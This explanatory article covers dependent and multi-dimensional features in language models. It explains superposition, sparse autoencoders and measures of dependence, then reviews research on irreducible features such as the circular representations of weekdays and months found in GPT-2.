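# Dependent features in language models and the interpretable subspaces they form

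## What are features, and how can they depend on one another?

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers that it computes with. Interpretability researchers try to find out what these numbers represent. They usually assume that each list is a sum of features, meaning properties of the input such as being in French or mentioning a bridge, and that each feature has its own direction. Many methods also treat features as separate, so that researchers can study each one alone. Features are dependent when knowing the value of one changes the probabilities for another. Since 2024, researchers have found dependent features that are easier to understand together than separately, because they span an interpretable subspace, which is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat part of the model's internal space. In the best-known example, the days of the week lie in a circle on a plane.

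### Hidden states and directions

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it holds one vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. This vector is called the token's hidden state at that layer. Its length depends on the model and ranges from 2,048 to 5,120 numbers for the models in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of interpretability tools for the Qwen family. A hidden state is therefore a point in a space of a few thousand dimensions, and a feature's direction is an arrow in the same space.

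Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write the idea as a sum. With h for the model's representation of a text,

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where aᵢ is the direction of feature i and zᵢ is the strength with which the feature is present. Their example is the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". Its representation should contain a term for tennis, one for each player, and others for a championship match, an event in England and a decisive victory. For nearly every other feature the model has, z is zero.

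Researchers call this picture the linear representation hypothesis. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) split it into two claims. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional, meaning that it lies along a line and a single number gives its value. The second is that a hidden state is a sparse sum of features, meaning that only a few of the many possible terms differ from zero. Roughly, Engels and colleagues reject the first claim and keep the second. If the day of the week needs two coordinates, for example, the hidden state can still be a sparse sum, with one term lying in a plane instead of along a line.

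*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has several counterexamples, including features represented as circles. The weak form is well supported, with directions found for sentiment, latitude and political leaning, but it is hard to see what could refute it, since failing to find a direction for one feature doesn't show that other features lack one.

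The survey also describes a model trained on records of the board game Othello. A linear probe, a direction fitted to labelled hidden states, separated black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy. A probe of the same model for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%, although only the definition of the feature had changed. Lee and colleagues hold that calling something linear has no clear meaning until someone specifies the model, layer, feature and data.

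### Superposition

A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, and a model presumably needs far more features than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how small networks get around this limit by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The number of such directions that fit grows exponentially with n. Storing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition.

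Features interfere with one another when their directions are not perpendicular. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, measures how much two directions overlap. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose the direction for "cat" in a plane is (1, 0) and the direction for "happy" is (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is 0.6, so a readout along the "happy" direction gives 0.6 when the text is about a cat and doesn't involve happiness.

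Reading a feature along a direction other than its own can reduce the leakage, as *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out with the same two concepts. A readout along (0, 1.25) gives exactly 1 for "happy" and 0 for "cat". But with more features than dimensions, no set of linear readouts can remove all the leakage.

Sparsity makes the remaining leakage tolerable, because features that are rarely active seldom interfere with one another, and a network can remove small values with a threshold. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

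### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

Nobody has a list of a model's features, and superposition hides them from anyone who looks at the numbers in a hidden state one by one. The usual tool for estimating the list is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a few active units out of many. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe the standard design, which has two steps:

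f = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

The encoder matrix E and the offset b give every unit a score. The function σ sets low scores to zero, which leaves a list f with few non-zero entries. The decoder then multiplies each active unit's value by that unit's column in the matrix D and adds up the results, plus an offset c, to get the reconstruction ĥ. Each unit is a latent, and its column in D is its decoder direction. Training looks for the matrices and offsets that minimise

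‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₀

which is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty λ for every active latent. Earlier versions penalised the sum of the latents' values instead of their number. Another common version has no penalty and simply keeps the k highest values.

An autoencoder's width is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number of latents active per token. McDougall and colleagues released autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models with widths from about 16,000 to a million and L0 targets from 10 to 150. *Qwen-Scope* turns a hidden state of 4,096 numbers into a list of about 64,000, of which 50 or 100 are nonzero.

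A latent is one autoencoder's estimate of a feature in the language model, and it can vary with the autoencoder's width, L0 and training run. Peng and colleagues cite earlier findings that autoencoders learn different latents even when only the random seed differs. In their own tests on two text-embedding models, though, about 70% of the latents in autoencoders of width 4,000 had a match in every one of five larger sizes, up to 131,000. They also note that dependence limits what autoencoders can distinguish, because none could tell apart two features that were active on exactly the same inputs.

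Sparse autoencoders have a mixed record. In *Position*, a paper on their uses, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) review an evaluation on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers using latents did no better than classifiers using the hidden states directly. They conclude that sparse autoencoders are better at discovering concepts nobody specified than at handling concepts a researcher already has in mind. Looking for unexpected groups of dependent features is a discovery task.

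An older method, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the perpendicular directions along which a cloud of points varies most. It returns at most as many directions as the space has dimensions, so it cannot list features in superposition. Researchers use it mainly to plot hidden states or latent activations along the two or three directions of greatest variation.

### Measuring dependence

Two events are independent when the probability of both equals the product of their separate probabilities:

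p(A, B) = p(A) · p(B)

Suppose that, over 1,000 tokens, latent A fires on 100, latent B fires on 50, and both fire on 25. If they were independent, we would expect both to fire on 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 5 tokens.

| Latents active on the token | Observed tokens | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 25 | 5 |
| A only | 75 | 95 |
| B only | 25 | 45 |
| Neither | 875 | 855 |

Over all tokens B fires 5% of the time. On the tokens where A fires, B fires 25% of the time. Pointwise mutual information expresses the gap for one outcome as a logarithm:

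log₂ [p(A, B) / (p(A) · p(B))] = log₂(0.025 / 0.005) = log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits

A value of zero means the two occur together exactly as often as chance predicts. Each additional bit doubles the ratio, and a negative value means they occur together less often than chance predicts. Linguists were using this measure long before researchers studied latents. In 1990, Church and Hanks applied it to 15 million words of news text in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, counting how often one word followed another within a window of five words. "Doctors" followed by "nurses" scored 10.7 bits, while "doctor" followed by "with", an uninteresting pair, scored 0.96.

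Mutual information, without the "pointwise", covers all the outcomes at once. It takes the logarithm for each row of the table and averages the four, weighting each by how often the row occurs:

0.058 − 0.026 − 0.021 + 0.029 ≈ 0.04 bits

The mutual information is much smaller than the pointwise figure of 2.3 because B rarely fires, so there is little uncertainty about it to remove. Whether B fires on a given token carries only about 0.29 bits of uncertainty, and knowing A removes roughly a seventh of that. The pointwise figure measures how much more often than chance A and B fire together, however rare they are, while mutual information is the average amount we learn about B per token by looking at A.

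Correlation, a more familiar but narrower measure of dependence, is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 to 1. For the on-off firing of A and B, it is about 0.31. Zero correlation implies independence for two on-off quantities but not for graded ones, because correlation measures only linear relationships. Suppose we place the seven days of the week at equal spacing on a circle, with one day at the far right, and pick a day at random. Its horizontal and vertical coordinates have zero correlation, yet the horizontal coordinate alone narrows the choice to at most two days. The mutual information between the coordinates is about 1.95 bits, compared with the 2.8 bits needed to identify a day.

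Latents that never fire together are dependent too. Suppose A still fires 100 times and B 50 times, but they never fire together, where chance predicts 5 joint firings. Seeing A fire then lowers the probability of B from 5% to zero. The pointwise mutual information is minus infinity, the correlation is about −0.08 and the mutual information is about 0.008 bits. This mutual information is a fifth of that for the pair that fired together, so a ranking by mutual information would put this pair well down the list even though A completely excludes B.

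Exclusion is also hard to establish for anything rare. Church and Hanks considered two words that each appear ten times per million. If the words were independent, they would occur together about once in ten billion words, so their not occurring together in a corpus of a few million words is no evidence that they avoid each other. The same arithmetic applies to latents that rarely fire.

### Words, firings and directions

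Discussions of related features often shift between three different relations without distinguishing them. Dependence between words is a property of text, independent of any model. For example, "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear in the same passages. Dependence between latents concerns which units of an autoencoder fire on the same token. Similarity of direction is the cosine similarity of two decoder directions, which is calculated without counting tokens.

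The months of the year show how much these kinds of dependence can differ. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that correlations between month words in Wikipedia text follow the order of the calendar, so the words are dependent. But a single token names only one month, so two latents that each fire on one particular month will not fire on the same token. Their decoder directions can still be similar, and Engels and colleagues used this similarity to group the latents for months.

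Dependence between features also doesn't fix the angle between their directions. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two hidden dimensions on two pairs of features. When the features in a pair were always active together, their directions were at right angles. When they were never active together, their directions were opposite. When a third pair crowded the space, features that were active together ended up side by side. Prieto and colleagues found a similar crowding effect with real text, in an autoencoder that stored which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage. Under tight compression, or with a training penalty on large weights, words that occur together received overlapping directions, so that "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". These are small networks with known features, and a large model may behave differently, but the results are enough to show that dependence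 can't be inferred from cosine similarity alone.

In a real model, latents can be similar even if they rarely fire together. In a December 2024 study, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom fitted a probe for number words in an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The latent whose direction was closest to the probe fired most strongly on "one" and hardly ever fired with the other number-word latents.

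Two studies from 2024 opened this line of work. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by similarity of direction and claimed that some features are irreducible, meaning that they occupy several dimensions and no rotation or shift splits them into independent or mutually exclusive parts. Their main evidence was the circles that weekdays and months form in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Clarke and colleagues instead grouped latents that fire together, using GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They claimed that most latents are independent, but that a small fraction fire together more often than chance would predict, in groups that map out interpretable subspaces.

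## When do several dependent dimensions count as one feature?

We can write any two features as a pair. If one number gives how French a text is and another gives how strongly it mentions a bridge, together they give a point in a plane, but calling that plane a single feature isn't useful. The days of the week on a circle seem different, because neither coordinate means much by itself. Engels and colleagues proposed a test to tell such cases apart that depends only on how often each combination of coordinates occurs.

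### The definition

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" defines a feature as a function f that maps each input in some subset of a model's possible inputs to a list of d numbers. The feature is active on the inputs in that subset. A weekday feature, for instance, might be active only on tokens that name a day, and give each of them two coordinates. Over a large body of text, these coordinates have a probability distribution p, which we can picture as a cloud of points, one for each token on which the feature is active.

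The test allows us to turn this cloud and slide it, but not to stretch it:

Rf + c = (a, b)

R is a rotation, c is a shift, and a and b are two groups that together make up all d coordinates. The feature is reducible if some choice of R and c satisfies at least one of two conditions.

Separable: p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b)

Mixture: p(a, b) = w · p(a) · δ(b) + (1 − w) · q(a, b), with w between 0 and 1

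In the separable case, a and b are independent. This condition keeps pairs that appear together without describing the same thing from counting as one feature. In the mixture case, δ(b) means that b is exactly zero, so a fraction w of the points lies in a lower-dimensional flat space, and the rest follow some other distribution q. This condition excludes collections of features that are active one at a time. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes either condition hold.

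Correlation alone, however strong, doesn't make two dimensions into one feature. Suppose two coordinates follow a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, each with a variance of 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. The points form a tilted elliptical cloud, and each coordinate carries about 0.74 bits of information about the other. If we rotate the cloud by 45 degrees to line up with the axes, the new coordinates have variances of 1.8 and 0.2 and a correlation of zero. For a Gaussian distribution, unlike most others, zero correlation implies independence, so the mutual information is also zero and the feature is separable. Every Gaussian distribution, in any number of dimensions, has a rotation that makes its coordinates independent.

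A one-hot encoding of dog breeds is an example of the mixture. Each of ten equally common breeds has its own axis, with a coordinate of 1 when a token names that breed and 0 otherwise. The coordinates are dependent because a token that names a poodle doesn't name a beagle. But the poodle coordinate is exactly zero on 90% of the tokens, so we can split it off with w = 0.9, and then do the same for the beagle.

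Points spread evenly around a circle are irreducible because they pass both tests. Their two coordinates are dependent despite having zero correlation, and rotating the circle doesn't make them independent because it leaves the distribution unchanged. The distribution isn't a mixture either, because a straight line meets a circle in at most two places and so can't contain an appreciable share of the points.

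### Two indices

Hidden states are noisy, and a cloud of real ones will never satisfy either condition exactly. Engels and colleagues therefore measure how close it comes. Their separability index is the lowest mutual information that any rotation can achieve:

S(f) = min I(a; b), over all rotations R

Their ε-mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band:

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε · √E[(v·f + c)²] ), over all v and c

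Here v is a direction and c is a shift, and in a plane they define a straight line. The formula counts the points whose distance from this line is less than ε times the typical distance. A good candidate for an irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

To compute S in a plane, Engels and colleagues centre the cloud of points, rescale it to a standard size and try 1,000 angles. At each angle they clip the points to a 6 by 6 square, divide the square into a 40 by 40 grid and calculate the mutual information from the share of points in each cell. The grid affects the result. The exact mutual information of a perfectly thin circle is infinite, and the estimate is finite only because the cells have width. When few points are spread over the 1,600 cells, even independent coordinates will look slightly dependent.

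To compute M, they find the best v and c by gradient descent, improving both over 10,000 small steps. A point is either inside the band or outside it, and such a hard edge has no slope for gradient descent to use. They therefore start with a blurred edge and gradually sharpen it. If a cloud has more than two dimensions, they score several planes through it and average the results.

We can work out the mixture index of simple shapes by hand. With ε = 0.1 and a continuous circle of radius 1, a band through the centre extends 0.07 to either side and holds about 4.5% of the points. The search can also move the band to the rim, where the circle runs nearly parallel to it. There the band holds about 22% of the points, which is the circle's index, compared with 90% for the ten breeds. The Gaussian cloud's index is about 8%, lower than the circle's, so the mixture index can't identify irreducible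 features without the separability index.

### Problems with the definition

Seven days do not form a continuous circle. If each day sits at exactly one point and the days are equally common, a line through any two days contains two sevenths of the data, or 29%. Under a strict reading, this satisfies the mixture condition, so the week is reducible. It can count as irreducible only under the softer indices, which need a cut-off. In tests on artificial clouds, Engels and colleagues took an index of 17.8% to mean that a cloud was probably not a mixture and 25.9% to mean that it probably was. At 29%, an ideal seven-point week would be classed as probably a mixture. They acknowledge that the indices give a "possibly subjective" degree of reducibility, and note that a more continuous circle would score lower.

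The ban on stretching also makes some independent features fail the test for separability. For example, if two independent features are each spread evenly over a range of values and their directions meet at 60 degrees, the points fill a slanted parallelogram. Evenly spread points have independent coordinates only when they fill an upright rectangle, and no rotation turns this parallelogram into one. Stretching the plane would fix this. Feature directions are never quite perpendicular under superposition, so the problem is general, but it is slight when they are nearly perpendicular.

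Whether a feature is reducible also depends on the text. Latitude and longitude, which Engels and colleagues give as an example of coordinates that occur together but are independent, are dependent for real places. A town at 45 degrees south is almost certainly in Chile, Argentina or New Zealand, while one at 45 degrees north could be in North America, Europe or Asia. In text about the whole world, towns form an irregular shape that no rotation will make separable. In text about a single rectangular state with evenly scattered towns, latitude and longitude would be independent. Whether the feature is reducible would therefore differ between the two cases, even if the model and its hidden states for any given town were the same.

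### A definition based on interventions

An appendix by Engels and colleagues contains another definition, based on what the model does with a subspace. Take a set of prompts, such as questions of the form "Two days from Monday is", and a way h of reading the answer, such as the day the model ranks highest. Let P be the projection onto a subspace, meaning the operation that keeps only the part of a hidden state lying in it, and let M be the rest of the model's computation after that layer. The subspace is a representation space if, for every pair of prompts j and k,

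h( M( (I − P)xⱼ + P xₖ ) ) = h( M(xₖ) )

In other words, if we take the hidden state for prompt j and replace only the part inside the subspace with the part from prompt k, the model gives its answer to prompt k. The entire space of hidden states always passes this test, so the definition looks for the smallest subspace that does. If that has more than one dimension, the representation is multi-dimensional. It is reducible if it splits into two perpendicular representation spaces, P₁ and P₂, for which running the model on each part and adding the outputs leads to the same answer as running it on both parts together:

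h( M(P₁x) + M(P₂x) ) = h( M(P₁x + P₂x) )

A definition based on how the model uses the dimensions is closer to what most people want to know. If a model used latitude only to judge the climate and longitude only to work out the time zone, they would be two features, even if they were statistically dependent across the world's towns. But this definition requires a set of prompts, and a different set might give a different answer. Engels and colleagues adopted the statistical definition because they wanted to search a model for features without choosing a task beforehand. They list its lack of interventions among the limitations of their study.

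### Superposition with planes

If some features need several dimensions, the sum that describes a hidden state has to change. Engels and colleagues call their version the multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis. It holds that a hidden state is a sum of many sparse, low-dimensional, irreducible features:

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … + Vₘfₘ

Each fᵢ is now a short list of numbers, and the matrix Vᵢ places it in its own subspace. The subspaces must be nearly perpendicular, meaning that any two unit vectors from different subspaces have an absolute cosine similarity of at most some small δ. If every feature has one dimension, the representation is the familiar sum of directions.

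A line takes up less room than a plane, so it matters how many planes can fit. Let n be the length of a hidden state and r the number of dimensions each feature takes. Engels and colleagues prove that a space of this size has room for at least

(1/r) · exp( C₁ n δ² / r² )

nearly perpendicular subspaces, and for no more than

exp( C₂ (n − r) δ² log(1/δ) )

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. Both numbers grow exponentially with n, so superposition remains possible with planes.

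The proof of the lower bound starts with a large set of nearly perpendicular single directions and groups them r at a time. Small overlaps between directions add up within the groups, so keeping planes within a δ of 0.1 requires single directions that overlap by no more than about 0.045, and there are far fewer of those.

The gap between the bounds is very wide. If the lower bound guarantees room for a million lines, it guarantees room for only about 16 planes. The upper bound is nearly the same for lines and planes when n is in the thousands. Engels and colleagues suggest that, if the lower bound is close to the truth, models are under strong pressure to represent each feature in as few dimensions as possible. They add that the lower bound assumes the worst case, where every feature has the maximum number of dimensions, while most features in a real model may have only one.

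Besides packing, capacity depends on how many features are active at once and how the model reads them. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) consider one-dimensional features, of which at most k are active at once, and ask how long the hidden state must be for a model to recover all their values. The required length grows in proportion to k with non-linear decoding, and roughly as k² with linear readouts. In both cases, it grows only logarithmically with the total number of features. They also show that the features' directions don't need to be nearly perpendicular to each other, as long as each direction is nearly perpendicular to the readouts for the other features. The near-perpendicular subspaces in the multi-dimensional hypothesis are therefore a convenient assumption, and a model could do without them.

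### The order of the days

Neither index depends on the order of the days around the circle. If all days are equally common, swapping Tuesday and Saturday leaves the cloud of points unchanged, so both scores stay the same and the feature is just as irreducible.

Jake Mendel's post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024) argues that the order of the days is what most needs explaining. Superposition explains why feature directions are not quite perpendicular, but it is consistent with any nearly perpendicular arrangement. Mendel imagines describing in words every feature of a model and when it is active, then having someone else choose a random set of directions for the features. The resulting copy would have the right features active on the right texts, but the days would no longer be in order, and Mendel expects the copy would be less useful to a model than the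 original.

One reader pointed out that the cosine similarities between all pairs of directions determine their whole arrangement, apart from an overall rotation, so adding them to the descriptions would restore the circle. But a table with a row and a column for every feature is hardly an explanation, and Mendel was unsure whether it counts as something a person understands.

The multi-dimensional hypothesis partly answers Mendel's objection. Under it, the week is a single feature, and the order of the days is part of the function f that gives each day its coordinates. The hypothesis allows for this order but doesn't explain why a model learns it. Mendel thought a theory of such arrangements might be added to superposition, but he also saw a substantial chance that a new theory would replace superposition.

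### Is a circle non-linear?

Engels and colleagues first released their paper in May 2024 under the title *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. That July, Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, responded with a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah took some of the blame for the word "linear", because the definition of linear representation in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Olah co-wrote, had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense.

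Olah regards mathematical linearity as the deeper claim. It means that a model represents several features at once by adding their vectors (composition as addition), and represents a stronger presence of the same feature with a longer vector in the same direction (intensity as scaling). A circle can satisfy both conditions. Each point on it defines a ray from zero along which only the feature's strength changes, and the meaning changes with the angle. Engels and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where the weekday and month circles grow wider as the feature becomes more intense, so the full shape resembles a cone.

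By this standard, the weekday circle is both multi-dimensional and linear. Olah thought that most interpretability methods could handle such features with little change. For instance, a linear probe for Tuesday still works because Tuesday has a direction. Olah wrote that researchers would be "back to the drawing board" if representations were not linear in the mathematical sense.

Recurrent networks, an older type of language model that reads text one token at a time into a single running state, can learn non-linear representations. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, describe networks that store several items in the same subspace at different orders of magnitude, like the layers of an onion. Every direction through the subspace crosses several layers, so no single direction isolates one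 item. Scaling a vector can also change which item it represents, because its size helps to determine the item, whereas a weekday vector at half its length still represents the same day, only more weakly.

Engels and colleagues published their paper in 2025 under the more careful title *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. This version cites Olah's note, describes its result as a refinement of the one-dimensional hypothesis, and leaves open whether models use any representation in a way that requires it to be non-linear.

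Lee and colleagues' 2026 survey still follows the older usage, listing the weekday circle with the onion as a counterexample to the claim that all features are linear directions. They are right under that wording, since a circle isn't a direction, but the circle and the onion have very different consequences for anyone who works with probes or sparse autoencoders. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. The disagreement over the circle is largely about which of these hypotheses is meant.

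### One feature or several?

Olah's rays are in effect one-dimensional features, and a multi-dimensional feature is a continuous, infinite collection of them. One could also describe the circle as several one-dimensional features that are active together. According to Anthropic's note, this kind of description is probably always possible, but continuity is a reason to prefer a single multi-dimensional feature. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, a single feature with a continuous range of values is the more natural account. Engels and colleagues tested this in Mistral 7B with phrases such as "very late on Tuesday", and the points shifted towards the neighbouring day.

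That result is also consistent with a theory, defended by Peng and colleagues, in which every feature has a single direction. They argue that correlations between the strengths of such features are enough to produce curves, even when the directions are unrelated. Suppose each day of the week has its own direction, perpendicular to the other six, and "late on Tuesday" activates Tuesday strongly and Wednesday weakly. As the week passes, the hidden state moves from one day's direction to the next, tracing a closed loop through seven dimensions. PCA would show this loop as a ring, with the days in order and the late hours between them.

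Whether this loop is irreducible depends on the space in which we apply the definition. In all seven dimensions, if the strengths change steadily, the coordinate for Tuesday is exactly zero for five sevenths of the week. The mixture index is therefore at least 71%, and the loop reduces to separate features. In the PCA plane, the same points form a seven-sided ring with a mixture index of about 23%, close to that of a circle. A ring in a PCA plot, even one with good scores on both indices, can therefore come from seven one-dimensional features whose strengths overlap.

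Peng and colleagues also prove a theorem that favours single directions. Suppose a set of one-dimensional features describes every hidden state exactly, using at most K of them at a time. Then no other set can describe the states exactly with fewer features at a time, and any smaller set must use at least 2K features for some inputs. Such a set, if it exists, is therefore a natural candidate for the model's real features. But the theorem assumes that every combination of K features occurs in some input, so it doesn't apply to the features in dispute. Weekdays, for example, violate the assumption because no hour is partly Monday and partly Thursday.

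Their evidence comes from experiments on text-embedding models, in which small sets of latents were enough to recover curved arrangements of dates and colours. This shows that one-dimensional parts can rebuild such a curve, as Olah had already granted in his note, but not that the model itself works with those parts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a language model counts the characters in a line of text, found that discrete features and a continuous curve can sometimes be equivalent descriptions of the same computation. An autoencoder can find the discrete features without a researcher specifying what to look for, but the discrete description breaks one simple shape into many small pieces, whose interactions the researcher then has to explain.

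## How did grouping similar directions reveal circles of days and months?

Each latent has a single direction, so no latent can represent a circle by itself. If a model has a circular feature, several latents must reconstruct it together, and a researcher has to find those latents to see the circle. Engels and colleagues assumed that such latents would have similar decoder directions, so they grouped the latents of two models by this similarity and examined what each group represented. They found nothing of interest in most groups, but in a few, the days of the week or the months of the year formed a circle in calendar order.

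### The search

The simplest version of the search computes the cosine similarity between every pair of decoder directions and links two latents if their similarity is above a threshold. A cluster consists of all the latents that can be reached from one another by following links, so two members don't have to be similar to each other. For example, the latents for Monday and Thursday may point in quite different directions, but they end up in the same cluster if a chain of similar latents connects them.

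The next step isolates what a cluster contributes to the hidden states. The researchers run the autoencoder on a large number of hidden states and set every latent outside the cluster to zero. For a cluster C, this leaves

r = Σ fᵢdᵢ, over the latents i in C

where fᵢ is the value of latent i on that token and dᵢ is its decoder direction. They skip any token on which no latent in the cluster fires. A hidden state for "Tuesday" might also carry information about the topic, the grammar and the author's tone, and this step removes whatever the other latents represent.

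Finally, the researchers apply PCA to the rebuilt points. They can then plot the points along two principal components and look for a shape, or compute the separability and mixture indices.

### Why many latents should share a plane

Two latents are enough to describe a plane, one for each coordinate, but both would have to fire on nearly every token where the feature is active. If only one of them fired on a sizeable share of these tokens, the corresponding points would lie on a line, and the feature would be a mixture. Training penalises every active latent, so an autoencoder with latents to spare can do better by placing many of them around the plane and using only the few close to each point. Engels and colleagues expected neighbouring latents in such an arrangement to be similar enough for the clustering to find them.

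A cosine similarity threshold of 0.5 links directions up to 60 degrees apart, so a flat ring centred on zero needs at least six evenly spaced latents to be unbroken. Two perpendicular latents in the same plane would have a cosine similarity of zero and would never be linked. In the May 2024 version of the paper, Engels and colleagues allowed for this case by proposing grouping latents by either cosine similarity or Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does. A pair that shares a plane should have a high Jaccard similarity. The final version uses cosine similarity alone and suggests combining the two measures in future work.

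### Artificial circles

Engels and colleagues tested the argument on points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. An autoencoder with two latents used both of them for every point. Because latents can only add positive amounts, two perpendicular latents that start from the centre reach just a quarter of the circle. The autoencoder's offset moved the starting point so that the latents could reach the rest. From (−1, −1), each latent has to add 1 on average, or 2 in total, which is close to the sparsity loss of 1.93 they measured.

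With ten latents, the offset stayed near zero, the directions spread out around the circle, and only some latents fired for each point. The sparsity loss fell to 1.27, and a run with a different random seed reached 1.28 with different directions. A continuous circle has no natural places for latents, so the individual directions are partly arbitrary, even though the plane they span is not.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents on a circle. The total loss fell gradually as each latent covered a shorter arc, and it levelled off only after dozens of latents. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the autoencoders didn't divide up the shape this way and the loss levelled off early. The points for real weekdays also vary in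 their distance from the centre, so the sparsity penalty may do less to encourage many latents than the results on the perfect circle suggest.

Unlike the artificial circle, weekdays have seven natural places to put a latent. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that latents in autoencoders for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B responded selectively to individual days. Across the curved concepts they studied, the autoencoders also used many more latents than the number of dimensions required. This agrees with the prediction that latents crowd into a small subspace, though the penalty may not be the only reason.

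The last artificial test checked the clustering itself. Engels and colleagues placed two circles on perpendicular planes in a ten-dimensional space and drew each point from one circle or the other. They trained an autoencoder with 64 latents, and each latent that remained in use lay almost exactly in one of the two planes. Sorting these latents into two clusters separated the planes correctly, and rebuilding the points from one cluster at a time recovered both circles almost exactly. The test was easy because only one circle was present at a time and the researchers knew to ask for two clusters. In a language model, many features are active at once, and nobody knows how many clusters there should be.

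### GPT-2 Small

Engels and colleagues used an existing autoencoder for layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, with about 25,000 latents. They grouped the latents by spectral clustering, which treats similarities as the strengths of links in a network and divides the network where the links are weak. The number of clusters has to be chosen in advance, and they chose 1,000. They then inspected plots for roughly 500 of the clusters. In three of them, the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a circle.

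Anyone who looks at hundreds of plots will see a few rings by chance, but a ring with the days or months in calendar order is much less likely. If we ignore where a ring starts and which way it runs, seven days can be arranged around it in 360 orders, and only one matches the calendar. Twelve months can be arranged in about 20 million. This supports the emphasis that *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* places on order.

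The circles don't appear in the first two principal components. For days and months they are clearest in the second and third, and for years in the third and fourth. According to Engels and colleagues, the first component is intensity, which runs along the length of the cone that these circles form. We can write a point on the cone as

s · (a, r cos θ, r sin θ)

where s is the intensity and the angle θ gives the day. The number a is how far all the days move along a shared direction at full intensity, and r is the radius of the circle at that intensity. If s doesn't depend on the day, the variance along the shared direction is a² Var(s), and the variance along each axis of the circle is r² E[s²] / 2. For example, if s is spread evenly between 0 and 1, these are a²/12 and r²/6, so intensity is the first component whenever a² is greater than 2r². A plot of the first two components then shows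 the cone from the side, and the circle is hard to see.

The shared direction also helps the clustering. Suppose each day has one latent and a² = 2r². The latents for neighbouring days then have a cosine similarity of 0.87, and even those for the days furthest apart on the circle have 0.37. Without the shared direction, these figures would be 0.62 and −0.90. The directions of weekday latents may therefore be similar largely because of what the days have in common, while the differences between them form the circle.

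### Ranking the clusters

Engels and colleagues then tested whether their two indices could have found the circles without anyone looking at plots. For every cluster, they measured both indices in the planes formed by components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5, and averaged the results. They multiplied the separability index by one minus the mixture index, so a high score suggests an irreducible feature. They also ranked the clusters on each index separately and scored each cluster by the smaller of its two ranks.

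| Cluster in GPT-2 Small | Components that show the circle | Rank by product | Rank by smaller position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 2 and 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Years of the twentieth century | 3 and 4 | 15 | 12 |
| Months of the year | 2 and 3 | 28 | 105 |

All three ranks by product are in the top 3% of the 1,000 clusters, which is good evidence that the indices measure something relevant. But the researchers had already identified the circles by eye, so the ranking is a test of the indices, not a separate discovery. The ranking also depends on an arbitrary choice of formula. With the alternative formula, 104 other clusters rank above the months.

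The weekday cluster does less well on an absolute scale. In the plane of its circle, its separability index is 0.95 bits, above the 0.5 bits below which Engels and colleagues considered their artificial clouds likely to be separable. But its mixture index is 47.5%, well into the range of probable mixtures and above the 29% of an ideal seven-point week. The measured figure is probably higher than the ideal because some days are more common than others, and because low-intensity tokens lie near the tip of the cone, where a narrow band can catch many of them. The weekdays are therefore a strong candidate only compared with the other clusters, most of which score worse.

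Eight clusters ranked above the weekdays by product, and none is a known circle. When Engels and colleagues coloured the points in the top-ranked clusters by the current token, clear patterns appeared in all of them. In two clusters, one for "such" and one for "B", the points also seemed to group by the next token, partly independently of the current one. They saw this as possible evidence of belief states, which represent how likely each hidden condition behind a text is, given what the model has read so far. Earlier work had found such states in small models trained on artificial data.

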